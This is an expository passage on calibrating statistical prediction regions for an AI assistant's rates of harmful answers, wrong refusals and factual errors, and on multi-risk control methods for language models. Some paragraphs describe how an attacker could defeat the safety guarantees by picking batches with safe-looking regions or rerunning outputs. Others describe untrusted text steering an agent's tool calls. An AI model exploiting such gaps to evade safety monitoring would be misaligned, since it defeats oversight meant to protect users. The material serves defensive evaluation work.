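In a hypothetical example, a developer sends an AI assistant batches of 1,000 tasks and wants to forecast three rates for each batch: harmful answers, refusals of harmless requests, and factual errors. The input X describes the batch, including its mix of topics and languages and the verdicts of an automated grader. The output Y contains the three rates as human graders would measure them.

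The developer must first decide whether one case is a single task or a batch of tasks. The batch is the safer choice because tasks in a batch may share a topic or a user, so they are not exchangeable with tasks from other batches. If batches come from a stable source and the assistant doesn't change, the batches are roughly exchangeable. The guarantee then covers new batches for the same release of the assistant.

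The guarantee does not cover the next release. Suppose the developer pools 500 batches from each of 12 past releases and calibrates on all 6,000 at a 90% target. In the worst case, all the batches of a release have the same forecast error. The threshold then equals the 11th smallest of the 12 release errors, and a new release falls at or below it with probability 11/13, or about 85%. The sample size for a claim about releases is 12, however many batches the developer collects from each. The 85% figure also assumes that releases are exchangeable, which is doubtful if each one improves on the last.

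The units also matter, because a transport region depends on them. A one-point change in the harmful-answer rate is more serious than a one-point change in factual errors, and also less common. The developer therefore divides each forecast error by its typical size, estimated on separate data:

| | Harmful answers | Wrong refusals | Factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for one batch | 2% | 5% | 8% |
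| Standard deviation of the error | 0.5 points | 1 point | 1.5 points |
| Highest acceptable rate | 3% | 8% | 12% |

The developer must also choose who labels the calibration data. With 199 batches, human graders would have to judge 199,000 answers. The developer can save labor by using the automated grader's labels to fit the transport map and human labels only to set the radius. Coverage still holds because the proof applies to any map fixed in advance. A biased grader would distort the region's shape but not its coverage of the human-measured rates.

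### Ordering outcomes from low to high

If the three standardized errors are independent and normal, the center-outward region of order 0.9 is a ball with a radius of 2.5 standard deviations. A batch with only 0.5% harmful answers lies 3 standard deviations below the forecast, so it falls outside the region even if the other two rates are exactly as forecast. One eighth of all misses are batches that are better than forecast on all three rates. Center-outward order treats unusually good outcomes as just as extreme as unusually bad ones, so both count toward the permitted 10% of misses.

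Thurin and colleagues faced the same problem in classification, where their scores are absolute errors and a low score is always good. They replace the ball with a reference distribution on the positive orthant, the set of vectors with no negative component. The reference vectors are

$$U_i = \frac{i}{n}\,\theta_i^+,$$

where $\theta_i^+$ is a random vector of nonnegative components that add up to one. The components of $U_i$ then add up to i/n, which serves as the rank. Optimal transport matches low scores to reference vectors near zero and high scores to those far from it. With a single output, the rank is the ordinary position from lowest to highest, and the region contains everything below a quantile.

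In the safety example, the developer would apply this map to the signed errors, where a positive error means the rate was worse than forecast. Calibration works as before. Thurin and colleagues tested the ordering only on classification, where coverage was more even across classes than with two standard scores.

Under the new order, a better outcome can have a higher rank. For example, a rule for two outputs might use only two reference vectors, (0.5, 0) with rank 0.5 and (0, 1) with rank 1, and give each error vector the rank of the reference vector with which it has the larger inner product. The error (2, 0.8) has inner products of 1 and 0.8, so its rank is 0.5. If the first error improves from 2 to 1, the inner products become 0.5 and 0.8, and the rank rises to 1. A region of order 0.5 would contain the worse outcome and exclude the better one. Adding every outcome that is at least as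 good on all outputs as some outcome already in the region fixes this and cannot lower coverage.

### Simultaneous limits

Most readers of a safety report want one limit per rate. For output j, the upper limit is the highest value that occurs anywhere in the region:

$$\hat U_j(x) = \sup\{\,y_j : y \in \hat C(x)\,\}.$$

Whenever the region contains the outcome, all three limits hold at once, so they have joint coverage of at least 1 − α without further correction. For a transport region, the calculation takes one small linear program for each accepted cell. If one of these cells is unbounded in the direction of higher rates, the limit is 100%, which is valid but gives no information.

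The table gives limits for the batch above. Its second row uses the score $\max_j (y_j-\hat f_j)/\sigma_j$, the largest standardized error, where a positive error means a rate was worse than predicted. The last row sets each limit separately, allowing the rate of harmful answers to exceed its limit in only 1% of batches and each of the other rates to do so in 4.5%.

| Upper limits with at least 90% joint coverage | Harmful answers | Wrong refusals | Factual errors |
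|---|---|---|---|
| Center-outward region, projected | 3.25% | 7.5% | 11.8% |
| Largest one-sided error | 2.9% | 6.8% | 10.7% |
| Separate limits, misses of 1%, 4.5% and 4.5% | 3.2% | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| Highest acceptable rate | 3% | 8% | 12% |

The projected limits all hold at once for 98% of batches. They are too cautious because calibration counts good outcomes as misses and projection then adds those outcomes back. The developer would reject this batch using the center-outward region but accept it using the one-sided score.

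No joint region can do better here if the developer reads only the three limits. The limits of any region with 90% coverage form a one-sided box with at least 90% coverage. For these errors, at least one side of such a box must be 1.82 standard deviations or more above the forecast, as in the second row.

### What certification does to the error rate

Suppose the developer skips human review for every batch whose whole region lies below the acceptable rates. Call such a batch certified, and call it harmful if any of its true rates exceeds its limit. A certified batch can be harmful only if its outcome lies outside its region, which happens for at most a share α of all batches. Therefore

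$$\mathbb{P}\big(\text{harmful}\,\big|\,\text{certified}\big) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{P}\big(Y\notin \hat C(X)\big)}{\mathbb{P}(\text{certified})} \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{\mathbb{P}(\text{certified})} .$$

If α = 0.1 and 20% of batches are certified, the bound is 50%. Out of 1,000 batches, 200 are certified and about 100 have outcomes outside their regions. Marginal coverage allows all 100 to be among the certified batches, so certificates based on a 90% region can be wrong half the time.

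This worst case is extreme, but misses may well concentrate among certified batches. A batch is certified when its forecast is low and its region is small, and both can happen because the model fails to detect a new kind of danger. If the calibrated regions covered 90% of outcomes at every input, at most 10% of certified batches would be harmful, whatever share of batches was certified, but no method can guarantee such coverage without assumptions.

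Lowering α reduces the bound, but fewer batches then qualify, which partly offsets the reduction. To bring the bound down to 5% with 20% of batches certified, the developer needs α = 0.01. The one-sided limit on harmful answers then rises from 2.9% to 3.4%, so the batch in the example is no longer certified.

*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) covers systems that pass a query through several language models in turn, and it counts the errors each stage accepts as a share of all queries. The bound above starts from the same kind of count, then divides it by the share certified. Without that division, a developer can make the reported share of batches that are both certified and harmful small by certifying very little.

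A direct check is more informative and doesn't require the region to be well calibrated. The developer fixes the certification rule, applies it to fresh batches and has people grade the certified ones. If none of 200 independent certified batches is harmful, the harmful share among certified batches is below 1.5% with 95% confidence.

### Wrong labels and chosen inputs

Coverage applies to the labels in the calibration data. Jonkers and colleagues used only the junior annotator's marks for the skull X-rays, because annotations differed systematically between parts of the dataset. Their regions therefore predict where that annotator would put the mark, which may not be where the anatomical point is.

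In the safety example, suppose the graders notice only 80% of harmful answers. A recorded limit of 2.9% then corresponds to a true rate of about 3.6%, which is above the acceptable 3%. More calibration batches would not reveal the error, because the same graders would judge them. False alarms also matter when harm is rare. If graders wrongly flag 1% of harmless answers, they add about 10 false cases to the 20 real ones in a batch.

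Replacing human graders with a model adds another source of disagreement. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) studies this for toxic text, using 10,000 prompts and 40 responses to each from LLaMA 2 7B. It uses a machine toxicity score to control the high end of the human score, and its experiments measure how the agreement between the two scores affects the overhead of control. Such a guarantee can still hold with a poor machine score if human scores set the threshold, but calibrating on machine scores alone would give a guarantee only about the machine score.

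Deliberately chosen inputs are harder to handle. Marginal coverage of 90% allows a tenth of the inputs to have no coverage. Someone who can see the regions and test the assistant can look for batches with a small, safe-looking region and a harmful outcome, then submit only those. Density-ratio weights do not correct for this selection, because it depends on the region itself.

Even 90% coverage at every input would not protect against someone who selects by outcome. If the assistant's answers vary from run to run, an attacker can repeat the same batch 20 times. With independent runs, the chance that at least one result falls outside the region is 88%. The developer can unintentionally create a similar problem by comparing 20 versions of the assistant on the same calibration batches and releasing the one whose regions look safest. The chosen version needs fresh calibration batches.

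### A separate budget for each risk

Joint coverage limits how often a region misses, but not which output causes the misses. If a region misses 10% of batches, harmful answers may cause every miss. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* about AI agents that act through tool calls, such as sending an email. Untrusted text may reasonably influence the body of the email but should never determine the recipient. If a method controls errors only for the call as a whole, many harmless fields can hide a failure in a dangerous one. Their method gives each type of field its own threshold and risk budget. In tests with six language models, it stayed within these budgets more consistently than the alternatives, including under adaptive attacks. However, the formal guarantee requires exchangeable data or recalibration.

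Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MultiRisk*, control several risks through a sequence of filters on a language model's answers. Filter j compares a score $S_j$ with a threshold $\lambda_j$. The first score above its threshold triggers an action, such as declining to answer or adding a warning. If filter j is the one that triggers, the loss $L_j$ is the cost $V_j$ of its action, and otherwise $L_j$ is zero. The average of $L_j$ must stay within a budget $\beta_j$. For the first filter, the method takes the lowest threshold that satisfies

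$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n L_1^{(i)} + V_1^{\max}\Big)\le\beta_1 .$$

The term $V_1^{\max}$ assumes the largest possible loss for the future case. With 199 calibration cases, a loss of 1 for each case that triggers the filter and a budget of 5%, at most nine calibration cases may trigger it. Each later threshold depends on earlier thresholds set with the same data, so the method computes it from slightly more cautious versions of those thresholds.

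Joshi and colleagues' method keeps every average loss within its budget when the data are exchangeable, the costs are bounded and the budgets are possible to meet. They show that simply matching the calibration averages to the budgets can lead to arbitrarily large risks. If the scores are continuous and three filters have costs between 0.5 and 1, then under some further conditions their method leaves at most 1.75 percentage points of the third budget unused with 1,000 cases.

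These budgets limit the filters' unwanted effects, such as the assistant declining to answer. Harm from answers that pass every filter counts only toward the quantity the method minimizes, which has no budget. To limit harmful answers directly, the developer can apply conformal risk control with each batch's harmful-answer rate as the loss, making the filter stricter until the average rate in the calibration data is low enough. With 199 batches and a budget of 2%, that average must be at most 1.5%.

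Controlling the average harmful-answer rate at 1.5% still allows as many as half of all batches to have a rate of 3%. A prediction region describes the rates in a single batch, so it is better suited to decisions about that batch. The separate limits in the earlier table keep 90% joint coverage while allowing misses on harmful answers in only 1% of batches, which raises the limit on harmful answers from 2.9% to 3.2%.

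A joint region helps when a decision depends on a combination of rates. Stricter behavior tends to reduce harmful answers and increase wrong refusals, so the errors in the two rates may be negatively correlated. Suppose both standardized errors are normal with a correlation of −0.8, and the developer needs an upper limit on their sum. Separate 95% limits allow a sum of up to 3.3, while the 90% ellipse allows at most 1.4. Calibrating the sum directly gives a limit of 0.8, which is the best choice if the developer knows beforehand that only the sum matters.
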